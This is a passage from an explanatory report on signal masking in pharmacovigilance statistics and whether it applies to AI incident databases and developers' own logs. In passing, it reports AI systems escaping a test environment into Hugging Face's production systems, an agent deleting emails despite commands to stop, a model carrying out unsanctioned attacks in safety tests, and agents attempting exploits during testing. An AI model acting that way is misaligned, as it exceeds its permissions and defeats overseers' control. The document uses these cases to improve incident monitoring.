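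Masking on this scale could hide a serious problem. Suppose a drug's reports mention osteonecrosis three times as often as those of a typical control. The drug's ROR would be about 0.5, making it look safer than average. Its ROR would reach 2 only if its reports mentioned osteonecrosis more than 12 times as often as the control's.

Masking may not explain the whole gap, however. Qi and colleagues attributed what remained after both removals to the other drugs with signals. But leukaemia, sickle-cell disease and HIV infection are themselves associated with osteonecrosis in these reports, and most people who take antihistamines or thyroid hormone have none of these illnesses, so those drugs would probably look safer than average even without masking.

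The original scan found 47 signals. After the first removal, 43 further drug names became signals, and after the second the number was 45. About 84% of these are drugs for groups of patients whose bone damage could plausibly be caused by steroids, cancer or an inherited blood disorder. Qi and colleagues did not check them as they had checked the original signals, so nobody knows how many are real. Two of the original signals disappeared because their cases came from reports that also named one of the removed drugs.

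### Why the figures differ so much

An average over many reactions can hide an extreme case. If just one of the 63 reactions in *An Experimental Investigation of Masking* had gained 43 signals, as osteonecrosis did, the total of 8,719 signals would have risen by 0.5%, which is within the range reported there. But a reviewer responsible for that reaction would have had almost twice as many signals to look at.

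The search method also affects how much masking is found. In the 2017 simulation by Maignen and colleagues, unmasking added 8.5% more signals under the PRR test and 6.6% under the lower-limit test. They describe the percentages from their real databases as very similar. The increase is roughly four times the highest figure from the practical rules in the FDA data, though the comparison is loose because the two groups used different databases and reactions. But a masking ratio calculated for each pair should find masking drugs that a general rule misses, and the brute-force search suggests there were many.

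Searching for single drugs can miss masking by a whole class. One statin might account for a modest share of rhabdomyolysis reports while statins together account for most of them, so removing that one drug would reveal little. *A Method for the Minimization of Competition Bias in Signal Detection* (2016) addresses this by looking for drug classes that account for a large proportion of a reaction's reports.

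The data in the 2010 study ended in 2005, before Covid-19 vaccination and the lawsuits over tenofovir. A low figure for one period is a poor guide to the next if a lawsuit or a vaccination campaign can change the reporting of a reaction within months. On the other hand, researchers chose to write about venlafaxine because it illustrates masking well, so cases like this show how strong masking can become but not how often that happens.

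The record suggests that masking is uncommon across a large and varied database but can be severe for a particular reaction when one product or class supplies most of the reports. Rare reactions are the most vulnerable, but osteonecrosis was masked despite having more than 24,000 cases, so a high count doesn't prevent masking when lawyers or the press can prompt thousands of reports about one drug.

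### How many unmasked signals are real

Nobody has systematically measured what proportion of unmasked signals turn out to be true. According to Maignen and colleagues, a fair test would require reviewers to judge each signal without knowing whether it was there from the start or appeared only after other reports were removed. They would have to judge it before the outcome was known, to avoid hindsight bias. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on other databases, because databases differ so much in size, the products they cover and the reports they accept.

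The authors expect unmasking to raise the false alarm rate, particularly when analysts repeat it. They also warn that an analyst could keep removing drugs until the expected result appeared. They do not recommend a threshold for when masking is serious enough to matter, but suggest judging a removal by how many of the signals it reveals hold up under clinical review.

Bright, Kontsioti and colleagues (2025), in *MCSG*, tested a new screening method that is meant to resist masking. It estimates the background rates repeatedly, each time leaving out the drug-reaction pairs whose counts look too unusual to be background. On a reference set with 69 active substances and 792 reactions, it performed better than the methods in routine use. This is useful evidence about accuracy, but a reference set contains pairs whose status people think they already know, so it can't be used to estimate how many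 unknown problems masking still hides.

The harm masking has done is also unknown. Masking delayed the venlafaxine signal for rhabdomyolysis by seven years, but a doctor or regulator could have noticed the reaction sooner by reading individual cases. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know when people first recognised each masked reaction by other means, and how many patients it affected before then.

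## Whether AI incident data meet the conditions for masking

Reports of one AI failure can mask another, as happens with drug reactions, only if three conditions hold. The new problem must have enough reports to produce a signal in the absence of masking. Some system or failure mode must be reported so heavily that it distorts the comparison. Each record must also name the system and the failure mode, because analysts need both to fill in the two-by-two table. The public AI databases have heavy, uneven reporting, but they are mostly too small or too loosely labelled for masking to be the main problem. Masking is more likely in developers' own logs.

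No published study appears to measure masking in AI incident reports or logs, so any estimate has to combine counts made for other purposes.

### Size and sources

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1828. Incident numbers are not an exact count, but the total was probably around 1,800. If incidents still have four or five reports each on average, that makes 7,000 to 9,000 reports.

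The database is growing faster. It gained 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. The incident numbering suggests that it gained about 210 more by mid-November. The figures to July come from a series of reviews by Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors. In the latest, *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns that many additions are old events that editors have only now researched.

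Few people submit reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Atherton had submitted 23% of them, and four named people had submitted about half. The most common sources of reports were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times. News is still the main source, though the database also includes organisations' own announcements. Four of the five newest reports on its front page in November 2026 were such announcements, including a Japanese city's notice that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.

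The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large, with 17,991 entries at the end of September 2026. Its software processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. But the monitor doesn't contain ten times as many failures, because the total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry is a consultancy's forecast of job losses, and another is a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about catastrophic risks.

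Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents and controversies in the AIAAIC Repository as of May 2024. The largest sector was media, entertainment, sports and the arts, with 21% of incidents, followed by cars with 9.5% and politics with 8.3%. Nearly half the incidents were in the United States. Combining the collections would count some events twice, and AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

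VigiBase held 39.9 million drug reports in 2026, roughly 5,000 times as many as the AI Incident Database. The simulation results on masking are supposed to hold above about 2,000 reports. The AI Incident Database has more reports than that, but slightly fewer incidents. Even when the total is large, a particular pair may have too few reports.

### Which problems and companies dominate

Jailbreaks and hallucinations are not the largest groups in the public data. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. In an earlier version covering about 1,200 incidents, 35% fell under malicious actors and 22% under system failures and limitations. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors category, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which is more than a quarter of the database. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors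 was 57%. Malicious actors and system failures are also the two largest categories in the current version.

Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of people, account for much of this. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that, since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Of the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 19 under errors in legal and other formal records, and 11 under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Hallucination is still common, and many of the incidents involving formal records include invented citations.

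One person's work can change these proportions. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, where reports of fake videos around an election had prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. The incidents are worth recording, but the search created a cluster much as lawyers did with osteonecrosis reports. Publicity may also add to such clusters, because the database draws on news, and coverage of a problem can bring in more reports of it. According to Abraham and colleagues, a post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale.

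Companies are harder to rank because many records don't identify one. In May 2024, Tesla was the most frequently named deployer, with 39 incidents (6%), followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28 and OpenAI with 20. In later data from the MIT AI Risk Repository, OpenAI and Meta were the most-reported developers, with 14% and 10% of the incidents involving the top ten. The developer was unknown in almost half of all incidents. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, Meta gets named, but usually not the tool that made the scam.

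The many scams by unknown tools are more likely to cause a false alarm about AI agents than to hide a new problem with them. Suppose incidents with no known developer make up 45% of the comparison group, and none of them involves an agent acting without permission. They would lower the background rate of unauthorised action, giving a masking ratio of 0.55. A named agent's PRR for unauthorised action would then be about 1.8 times what it would be without them.

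The same scams could hide a problem with a particular fraud tool. If fraud makes up 27% of the incidents involving all other systems, a voice-cloning product cannot have a PRR above 3.7 for fraud, even if every incident involving it is a fraud. If fraud makes up 57%, the maximum is 1.75, which is below the usual threshold of 2, so the product would give no signal.

### Counting reports or incidents

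Drug safety reports usually each concern a different patient, whereas several reports in the AI Incident Database may be different newspapers' accounts of the same event. In August 2024, Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, downloaded 3,545 reports on 721 incidents from the database, an average of 4.9 reports per incident. Ledford also found an average of 11 articles per incident among the OECD's worker-related incidents in the United States.

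An average hides large differences in press attention. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page shows 58 reports on a lawyer who gave a court invented cases from ChatGPT, and 46 on a claim that ChatGPT helped a man plan a shooting at Florida State University. The database has only one report on an AI agent that tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. If analysts count reports, the lawyer incident gets 58 times the weight of the agent incident, although each is a single event.

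Repeated coverage of one event can also create a signal by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the limits of their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The database has 12 reports of this single incident, four times the usual minimum of three. The minimum is meant to guard against coincidence, but it can't do so when all the reports describe the same event. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because the formula treats the 12 articles as independent observations.

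Counting incidents avoids that mistake but can make a widespread problem look small. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* concerns OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence each week. It counts as one incident, the same as a single car crash. A case in which Discord's moderation software wrongly banned more than 8,000 people also counts as one. The OECD monitor counts a series of British safety tests as one hazard, even though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of the simulations.

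The database's editors foresaw part of this problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed calling a repeat a "variant" if it shared its causes and systems with a known incident and produced similar harms. Filing variants under the original incident keeps a familiar failure from inflating the incident count, which limits masking. But an analyst who counts only original incidents would miss a rise in repeats. The paper also proposed the term "issue" for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. An agent that ignored an instruction without harming anybody might therefore not count as an incident.

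Incidents are a better unit than reports for disproportionality analysis because they are closer to being independent. The number of reports is mainly useful as a measure of publicity.

### A rough masking factor for Tesla

Tesla is a convenient test case because nearly all its incidents concern driving. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page shows 43 incidents involving the company's own technology or its claims about it. Forty are about driving, two about factory robots and one about misleading marketing. The 43 incidents have 285 reports, 246 of them about driving.

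The calculation also requires the share of driving failures among everyone else's incidents. Abraham and colleagues counted 75 self-driving incidents with 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) gives 962 incidents and 4,743 reports for the whole database. The 75 incidents may include Tesla's driver-assistance crashes or cover only fully driverless cars, so the table gives both results. Both are estimates because the counts come from different dates.

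| | Counting incidents | Counting reports |
|---|---|---|
| Driving's share of Tesla's total (f₁) | 93% (40 of 43) | 86% (246 of 285) |
| Driving's share of everyone else's total (f₀) | 4–8% | 7–13% |
| Masking factor, (1 − f₀)/(1 − f₁) | 13–14 | 6–7 |

So removing driving failures would make Tesla's PRR for any other kind of failure about 13 times as high when counting incidents, but only six or seven times as high when counting reports. The difference comes largely from one 2016 incident about poorly performing factory robots, which has 28 of Tesla's 39 reports on anything other than driving. Without that incident, the PRR would be more than 20 times as high when counting reports.

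These factors are large, comparable to some of the strongest masking in drug data, but the driving incidents have almost nothing to mask because only three other incidents remain. Two of these involve factory robots, too few to meet the three-case minimum whatever their ratio was. If we counted reports instead, the factory robots would have 33 and pass easily, but those reports cover only the same two events. The factors are also large partly because most of Tesla's AI is in cars. We should therefore expect a high share of driving incidents, and removing them could make Tesla's other failures look unusually frequent.

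Tesla could also mask driving problems in other companies' cars. It accounts for 53% of driving incidents if the 75 driving incidents include its own, and about 35% if they don't, which gives a masking ratio of roughly 1.5 to 2. But this is unlikely to hide the signal for a carmaker whose incidents are nearly all about driving, because driving makes up at most about 12% of the whole database. Such a company would have a PRR of eight or more even with Tesla in the data. Reviewers would learn little from that signal, though, because a carmaker's incidents are expected to be about driving.

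OpenAI and hallucination would be a more useful pair to test, but the published tables give only separate totals for each developer and each kind of failure. They do not show how many of OpenAI's incidents involve hallucination, or how many of other developers' incidents do. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the data needed for these counts. It sorts 499 incidents into 14 failure modes, including hallucination, malicious use and failure of safety guardrails, and records every mode that applies to each incident. The coded data are public, so somebody could match them with developers' names. Because the coding records overlaps, it could also show how many reports of a rarer failure would be lost if the hallucination reports were removed. The results would still describe press coverage, and Li and colleagues warn that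 their data probably do not reflect how often each harm occurs.

### Too few incidents for masking to matter

Most combinations of system and failure mode are rare in the AI Incident Database. Suppose a system and a failure mode each account for 1% of 1,800 incidents, or 18 incidents each. The expected count for the pair is then 18 × 18 / 1,800 = 0.18. Even if the system's true rate of that failure is three times the expected rate, the average count is only 0.54. The table shows results for the same pair in larger collections, using a simple model of chance in which incidents occur independently (a Poisson distribution).

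| Collection | Records | Expected count | Chance of at least three records if the true rate is three times the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,800 | 0.18 | 2% |
| OECD monitor | 17,991 | 1.8 | 91% |
| VigiBase | 39.9 million | 3,990 | almost 100% |

Even if the system had the failure ten times as often as expected, the pair would have only a 27% chance of reaching three incidents in the AI Incident Database. A pair with two incidents fails the usual rule whether or not masking changes its ratio, so the problem is already hidden by the small number of incidents.

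Using broader categories puts more incidents in each cell but makes the result less informative. Between May and July 2026, the database added at least six incidents involving Waymo, a robotaxi company. They concern a collision with a cyclist, a car on light-rail tracks, an obstructed ambulance, a flooded road, closed construction zones and a firework that set a car alight. A "driving failure" category would put all six in one cell, but an engineer looking for a new fault would want narrower categories, which would leave only one incident in each cell.

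The database is also sparse over time. Self-driving cars are among its best-documented subjects, yet Abraham and colleagues found no incidents in 57% of the 128 months they studied. Reports came an average of 170 days after the event, so a recent problem is even less likely to have three incidents on record. Some subjects hardly appear at all. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker showed no more than three incidents a year about socioeconomic and environmental harm, one of the repository's main risk categories.

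### Labels that don't fit the table

The OECD monitor looks large enough for masking to matter, but its labels don't describe failure modes. They cover things like the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task. In September 2026, the monitor's software gave the same task label, "goal-driven organisation", to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, Meta's deletion of a woman's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and a combat drone that beat human pilots in simulations. All three also have the same autonomy label. An analyst who relied on these two labels couldn't distinguish a model escaping its test environment from a faulty account ban.

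A newer OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the coverage into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. The themes are useful for tracking what journalists write about, but health, for example, could include a hallucinated diagnosis, a privacy breach and a deepfake advertisement for pills, so it would not work as a column in the table.

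Labels in the other collections aren't much better suited to the purpose. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC shared only six data fields, so analysts can't simply combine the two to get larger counts. Ledford found no direct way to select incidents about work from the AI Incident Database. Keyword searches returned 126 incidents, and a manual check left 57.

Language models can do some of this sorting. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with human reviewers. The categories must also be narrow enough to separate different kinds of failure. In the earlier version of the tracker, most incidents under system failures went into one subcategory, "lack of capability or robustness".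 A chatbot that invents a source and a car that fails to detect a cyclist could both belong there.

Some incident reports don't name the AI system involved. In incident 1828, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another firm's safety tests. Epoch AI chose not to name the models because it hadn't verified which ones were involved. This was sensible, but it means one of the most relevant incidents in the database can't count towards a signal for any particular model.

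### Developers' own logs

Scarcity is much less of a problem inside the companies. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the ChatGPT users showing signs of serious distress in one week outnumber all the reports in the AI Incident Database by more than ten to one. A company with that many conversations could have hundreds of flags even for a rare failure, and whether the pair gives a signal would then depend on the other flags in the company's data.

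A developer usually compares its own models, products or versions. Suppose jailbreak attempts make up 90% of the flags on a new model, because users are testing its limits, and 50% of the flags on older models. The masking factor for the new model's other failures is then 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the new model's share of flags for deceiving users were three times the older models' share when jailbreaks were excluded, its PRR for deception would be only 0.6 when they were included, and it would look safer than the older models. These figures are invented, but a new release, a popular jailbreak or a change to one classifier could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

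The choice of unit also matters here. One person running an automated attack could trigger 10,000 flags in an afternoon, much as one event can lead to dozens of news articles. Counting accounts or separate attacks would reduce this duplication. This form of masking would arise only if developers screened the flags alone and did not count failures per session.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether that happens, because developers publish little of this data, and what does become public may come late. OpenAI's systems flagged violent chats by a user whom police later identified as the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. Staff reviewed the chats and banned the account, but the company did not alert the police until after the attack. The AI Incident Database now has 44 reports on the case. The case shows that a company can know a lot before anything reaches the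 public record. It is not evidence of masking, because staff had seen the flag and decided not to alert the police.

To test its logs for masking, a developer would need to know the number of flags for each model version and category, and which flags came from the same account or attack. It could publish those counts without publishing anyone's conversations.

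## Removing the dominant reports and recalculating

A developer that finds masking in its logs can remove the reports responsible and recalculate the ratios. The hard part is choosing which to remove. Drug safety researchers have tried deleting the product that masks a pair most strongly, setting aside all unusually influential pairs in a second analysis, and estimating background rates with a model that ignores improbable counts. All three methods can produce false alarms, and they rely on features of drug data that AI data only partly share.

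### Deleting the strongest masking system

The most direct correction uses the masking ratio. For AI data, the analyst would take these steps for each pair of system and failure mode:

1. Calculate the masking ratio of every other system for that pair.
2. Pick the system with the highest masking ratio, provided it is above 1.
3. Take that system's reports out of the comparison group, but keep any report that also names the system under study.
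4. Recalculate the PRR and apply the usual thresholds.

The products that Maignen and colleagues removed this way in 2014 were already known to cause the reaction, so an experienced reviewer could probably have guessed many of them.

Each calculation is short, but there are many of them. A company with 100 products and 20 failure modes has 2,000 pairs, and each pair has 99 possible masking products, which makes 198,000 calculations. Doubling the number of products to 200 doubles the pairs to 4,000 and roughly quadruples the calculations to 796,000. Maignen and colleagues (2017) describe the amount of computation as growing with the square of the number of pairs. A drug database with 5,000 drugs and 10,000 reactions would need about 250 billion calculations if every combination had reports.

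For the plain ratio of observed to expected reports, on which the information component is based, the masking effect depends on the masking product and the failure mode but not on the system under study, so the company with 100 products would need only 2,000 calculations. Maignen and his co-authors found no similar shortcut for the lower confidence limit, and they warn that unmasking a large database takes extra staff and computing.

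A bigger weakness, as with the statins, is that the method removes one product at a time. Suppose a failure mode has 100 reports in the comparison group, with 45 from one version of an assistant, 45 from the next version and 10 from all other products. If both versions are a small part of the database, removing either one raises the ratio for other systems by a factor of only 1.8, while removing both raises it tenfold. Trying every pair of products would find these two, but with 100 products there are 4,851 pairs for each ratio, and 156,849 sets of three. Grouping related versions before starting is easier.

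Sometimes there is no obvious group to remove. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest that many different events reported with the asthma drug montelukast, particularly psychiatric ones, may together be masking other reactions to it. They call this diffuse masking and consider it especially hard to detect.

In the AI Incident Database, removing reports about the system with the strongest masking effect would mostly reveal noise. Without those reports, the comparison group may contain only one incident of a rare failure mode, and a second would halve the ratio.

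Developers' logs contain enough flags for this method, and recalculating for a few dozen model versions takes very little computing. But this ranking helps find only problems hidden by reports about other systems. If jailbreaks make up 90% of the flags on a new model, deleting an older model's reports leaves those flags in the new model's total. The developer would also have to rank failure modes, then remove jailbreak flags from every model.

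A developer also has fewer systems to compare. Deleting one drug out of thousands usually leaves the comparison group almost intact, but deleting one model version out of five may remove most of it. The remaining versions might be old and have few users, which would make them a poor comparison for a popular new model.

### Setting influential pairs aside

The method in *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* deals with masking in both directions. It looks for influential outliers, which are pairs with such extreme reporting that they distort the results for other pairs. Applied to AI, it would work roughly like this:

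1. Screen all the reports as usual and keep the list of signals.
2. Measure how strongly each pair masks other pairs that share its system or its failure mode.
3. Set aside the pairs with a large effect, however many there are for one system or failure mode.
4. Screen the data again without them, and add any new signals to the original list.

The last step makes this a parallel analysis. No reports are permanently removed from the database, and a signal from the ordinary screening stays on the list even if it disappears in the second screening.

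The study tested the method on VigiBase and on a regional collection of reports from Shanghai. The number of signals rose by 3% overall in both. For some serious reactions, including rhabdomyolysis, heart attack and low blood sugar, it rose by 25% to 50%, and signals appeared one to two years earlier. The second analysis kept the rate of spurious signals at 1%. This suggests that few of the signals were due to chance, but a drug and a reaction can be strongly associated without the drug being the cause.

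Influential outliers were common even though they hid few signals. In VigiBase, 23% of reports listed one, and 27% of reactions and 5% of drugs appeared in at least one. In the Shanghai data, 18% of reports listed one, but only 2% of reactions and 3% of drugs appeared in any. Permanently deleting all those reports would remove nearly a quarter of VigiBase to gain 3% more signals, which is a good reason to keep the original analysis alongside the recalculated one.

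The gain of one or two years doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the delay depends on how fast reports arrive. In the earlier example of unauthorised action, system A needed 16 reports to give a signal with system B in the data and six without it. If the rest of the database stayed the same, needing ten fewer reports would save ten months at one report a month, or five days at two a day. Even five days could matter if the failure is dangerous and the product has millions of users.

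The result also depends on which reports the analyst removes. In their venlafaxine example, Fusaroli and colleagues removed only the reports of statins with rhabdomyolysis and kept the other statin reports. Doing the same in the AI example would remove B's 300 reports of unauthorised action but keep its other 4,700. A's PRR would then be 6.7, compared with 6.3 if all of B's reports were removed. The 6.7 is slightly too high because B now appears never to act without permission.

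The error is much larger if B dominates the database. Suppose B has 93,000 reports, as many as all the ordinary systems combined, and 300 of them again concern unauthorised action.

| Reports removed | A's PRR |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| All of B's reports | 6.3 |
| Only B's reports of unauthorised action | 12.7 |

Removing only the 300 reports doubles the PRR compared with removing B entirely. A developer with one very popular product could get false alarms this way for all its smaller products. Removing the whole product would be safer when it supplies a large part of the data.

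With that precaution, a parallel analysis suits developers' logs better than deleting one system at a time. It can handle both a large number of jailbreak flags on one model and a notorious failure in another, and it doesn't require each failure mode to have only one dominant system.

The developer should deal with repeated records of the same incident before looking for outliers. Fusaroli and colleagues show why with the cancer drug docetaxel. The VigiBase database has 886 reports linking the drug to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, when 101 would be expected. They found that 95% of those reports list the same seven events, a combination that occurs only six other times in the database and probably comes from a single lawsuit. When they removed every report listing all seven, 67 reports of anhedonia with docetaxel remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

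An automated attack on an AI model would leave a similar trace, such as thousands of flags with nearly identical prompts. Merging these flags into one record might remove the outlier altogether. In the public databases, merging articles about the same event leaves most pairs with so few incidents that the analyst can't tell an outlier from chance variation.

### Estimating the background with MCSG

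Both methods above start from a ratio that masking has already distorted, then look for what distorted it. Markov Chain Signal Generation (MCSG), which Bright and colleagues published in December 2025, instead estimates the background rates and looks for unusual counts at the same time.

A background rate is how often an event would appear in reports about a product with no special connection to that event. MCSG treats these rates as uncertain and estimates them with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible rates and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The model is hierarchical, meaning that the rates share a common distribution, which the data help to determine. Estimates based on few reports therefore stay closer to the typical rate.

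No simple formula gives the rates, so a program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling to draw many plausible sets of them, each starting from the previous one. After each draw, it calculates how probable each observed count would be under the current rates and leaves out the improbable counts when it draws the next set. An extreme pair is therefore unlikely to raise the background.

In a simplified example, ten AI systems have 1,000 reports each. System B has 40 reports of unauthorised action, system A has eight and the other eight systems have two each. The PRR for A is only 1.3. Suppose the analyst uses a simple average as the background and leaves out any count with less than a 1% chance of being so high or so low.

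| Counts in the background estimate | Background rate per 1,000 reports | Chance of eight or more for A |
|---|---|---|
| All ten systems | 6.4 | 31% |
| Without B | 2.7 | 0.6% |
| Without A and B | 2.0 | 0.1% |

At first, only B looks unusual. Leaving B out lowers the background rate enough that A, at four times that rate, looks unusual too. MCSG works with thousands of sampled rates instead of one average, so its results also reflect how uncertain the background is.

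Bright and colleagues tested MCSG on artificial data that included one pair with a very strong masking effect, and it did better than the methods in routine use. In another artificial dataset, most pairs had a constant background rate, and MCSG correctly identified the pairs whose rates they had changed, despite strong masking. On part of the FDA's database, it separated known reactions from pairs with no known connection and also found pairs that other researchers had suggested.

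The researchers built the artificial data with a constant background, so those tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The FDA data are a harder test, but Bright and colleagues used only a subset of them. They recommend MCSG for data with many pairs, most of which should be at the background rate. MCSG takes minutes or hours to run on large datasets, so they suggest using it for occasional scans, such as a quarterly check of a whole database.

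Drug data fit that assumption reasonably well because most drugs are unrelated to most reactions. AI systems are more specialised, and many failures are possible only for some of them. An image generator can't crash a car, for example. Tan and colleagues distinguish such impossible combinations, called structural zeros, from possible ones that nobody has reported. Drug data have structural zeros too, such as an injection-site reaction to a pill, and some newer statistical models allow for them explicitly.

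Mixing very different AI systems could leave MCSG without a usable background. Suppose five chatbots each have 20 reports of invented citations per 1,000, and five driving systems have none. The average is 10, which matches none of them. Under the 1% rule in the simplified example, all ten counts would be removed as improbable, leaving none for the next estimate. The full model is more flexible, but it can't estimate a typical rate if there isn't one. The public AI databases contain many such mixtures and too few incidents for stable estimates.

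A developer's logs are more suitable if they are used to compare versions of one model doing similar work. Even then, retraining can change many behaviours at once, so a new version may differ from the older ones in most categories. A fault in a model that many products share is a more serious problem. Suppose seven of ten products run on the faulty model and have eight reports of unauthorised action per 1,000, while the other three have two. The average is 6.2, and none of the ten counts is improbable by the 1% rule, because the fault has raised the average they are compared with. The PRR would not reveal the fault either, since it would be only about 1.3 for each product that uses the faulty model, and deleting any one product would hardly help.

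MCSG is therefore worth trying on large internal logs, as long as the developer groups similar products first and doesn't treat a lack of signals as evidence that a shared model is safe.

### False alarms and lost signals

Unmasking makes it easier for some drug-reaction pairs to qualify as signals, and some of those will qualify by chance or because of uneven reporting. In the 2017 simulation by Maignen and colleagues, removing both masking and background dilution produced a net gain in signals of about 5% under both the PRR test and the lower-limit test. We can't tell from the simulation how many of the added signals were false, because its made-up tables don't realistically represent which drugs cause which reactions.

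A parallel analysis also gives each unrelated pair another chance to look unusual. With 10,000 unrelated pairs and reasonably large counts, about 250 would pass a test on the lower end of a 95% interval by chance. A second analysis could bring the total to between 250 and 500, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Fusaroli and colleagues advise correcting for this, for example with 99% intervals, which would reduce the total to between 50 and 100. A strong signal would survive the stricter test. In the AI example, the lower limit for system A without B would fall from 3.5 to 2.9.

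Tan and colleagues describe the likelihood ratio test, a more formal way to control false alarms. For one drug, the analyst keeps the total for each reaction fixed, distributes the drug's reports among the reactions at random, as if the drug and the reactions were unrelated, and records the most extreme result. After repeating this many times, the analyst counts a real result as a signal only if it exceeds nearly all of those extremes. This limits the chance of any false signal for that drug. But the expected counts still come from all the reports, so the test doesn't remove masking unless the analyst has already dealt with the dominant pairs.

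EMA suggests limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a high ratio could exclude reactions that raise a patient's risk only moderately. This advice would suit a developer that receives hundreds of flags for even a rare failure, since it could require ten separate reports instead of three. The same rule would remove most of the few signals in the AI Incident Database.

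Removing reports can also remove a true signal. Some of the 27 signals that disappeared when Klein and colleagues removed precautionary reports may have been false, but an analyst can't tell which ones from the recalculated ratios.

Reports that name two products need particular care. Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of reports of rhabdomyolysis that name both the antibiotic azithromycin and a statin. The statin might explain those cases, but so might an interaction between the two drugs. An AI agent might likewise delete files only when it uses a particular plug-in. If the analyst removed every report that named the plug-in, the agent would look safe.

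A parallel analysis avoids this loss because the original signals stay on the list. However, reviewers have more to read, including signals that unrelated reports may have inflated. If they can't review the whole list, the developer could rank the new signals by severity so that reviewers start with those about loss of control or physical harm.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing which reports to remove. If the reports for each of ten products can be kept or removed, there are 1,024 versions of the analysis, and one of them may well show what the analyst hoped to find. An AI developer might hope to find no signal, and could make an embarrassing one disappear by removing or restoring certain reports.

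Setting the rules in advance removes much of that freedom. In their study of osteonecrosis, Qi and colleagues specified both stages of removal before they began. At each stage, they recorded the results for the negative controls, what happened to every original signal, and which new drugs met all four of their statistical tests, so readers can see what each removal changed.

A developer could similarly write down which versions to group together, how large a masking ratio justifies a removal, how many rounds to run and which correction to use for false alarms. It could also choose negative controls, each pairing a system with a failure mode that has no plausible connection to it. If unmasking turns many of these pairs into signals, the method is too aggressive. Since there is no recommended cut-off for the masking ratio, the developer would have to test several on old data and choose one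 before analysing new data.

Fixed rules can still be bad, so a better test is the blinded review that Maignen and colleagues call for. For AI logs, a developer could mix signals from the ordinary screening, signals that appeared only after unmasking and some pairs that neither analysis flagged. Reviewers would then read the underlying sessions, without knowing which group each pair came from, and decide whether the behaviour was real. If they confirmed 30% of the original signals, 20% of the unmasked ones and 2% of the rest, unmasking would be finding real problems for a reasonable amount of review work. If they confirmed only 3% of the unmasked signals, unmasking would mostly waste their time.

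Developers could do this faster than drug regulators because they may have a full record of a session and can often rerun the same model under similar conditions. Regulators depend on what a doctor or patient wrote down, and can't repeat the event to see whether the drug caused it.

### What European guidance advises

European guidance allows unmasking but does not routinely require it. Much of the guidance draws on PROTECT, a research project run by regulators, companies and universities from 2009 to 2015. According to the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017), the project's study of masking found that it rarely changed whether a pair was flagged, and that the affected pairs mainly involved rarely reported reactions. But the study assumed that exactly one drug masked each reaction, so it could have missed much of the masking by a group of drugs such as the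 statins. An analysis of AI reports that made the same assumption could miss much of the masking by two versions of the same assistant.

PROTECT published 39 recommendations in *Good Signal Detection Practices* (2016). According to Maignen and colleagues, the recommendations support using an unmasking algorithm where masking is substantial or a concern, but only as a point to consider. The European Medicines Agency's *PROTECT* (2016), a short summary of the results, doesn't mention masking. It emphasises testing any screening system on the database where it will be used, and analysing subgroups of patients.

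EMA's 2017 guideline takes a similar approach. It mentions masking in its discussion of how differences between patients, regions and periods can distort a ratio, and recommends judging subgroup analyses by how well they perform in practice. It also recommends that organisations specify and validate their decision process in advance as far as possible, and document it fully. An unmasking procedure should be able to meet the same standard.

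Fusaroli and colleagues give more direct advice for the stage after a signal, when reviewers examine a particular pair. They recommend excluding competing drugs, competing events and large inputs of unrelated reports where relevant. This is sensible because a reviewer who knows the case can choose what to remove more carefully than an automatic rule can. But it helps only if somebody is already examining the pair, and masking can prevent that.

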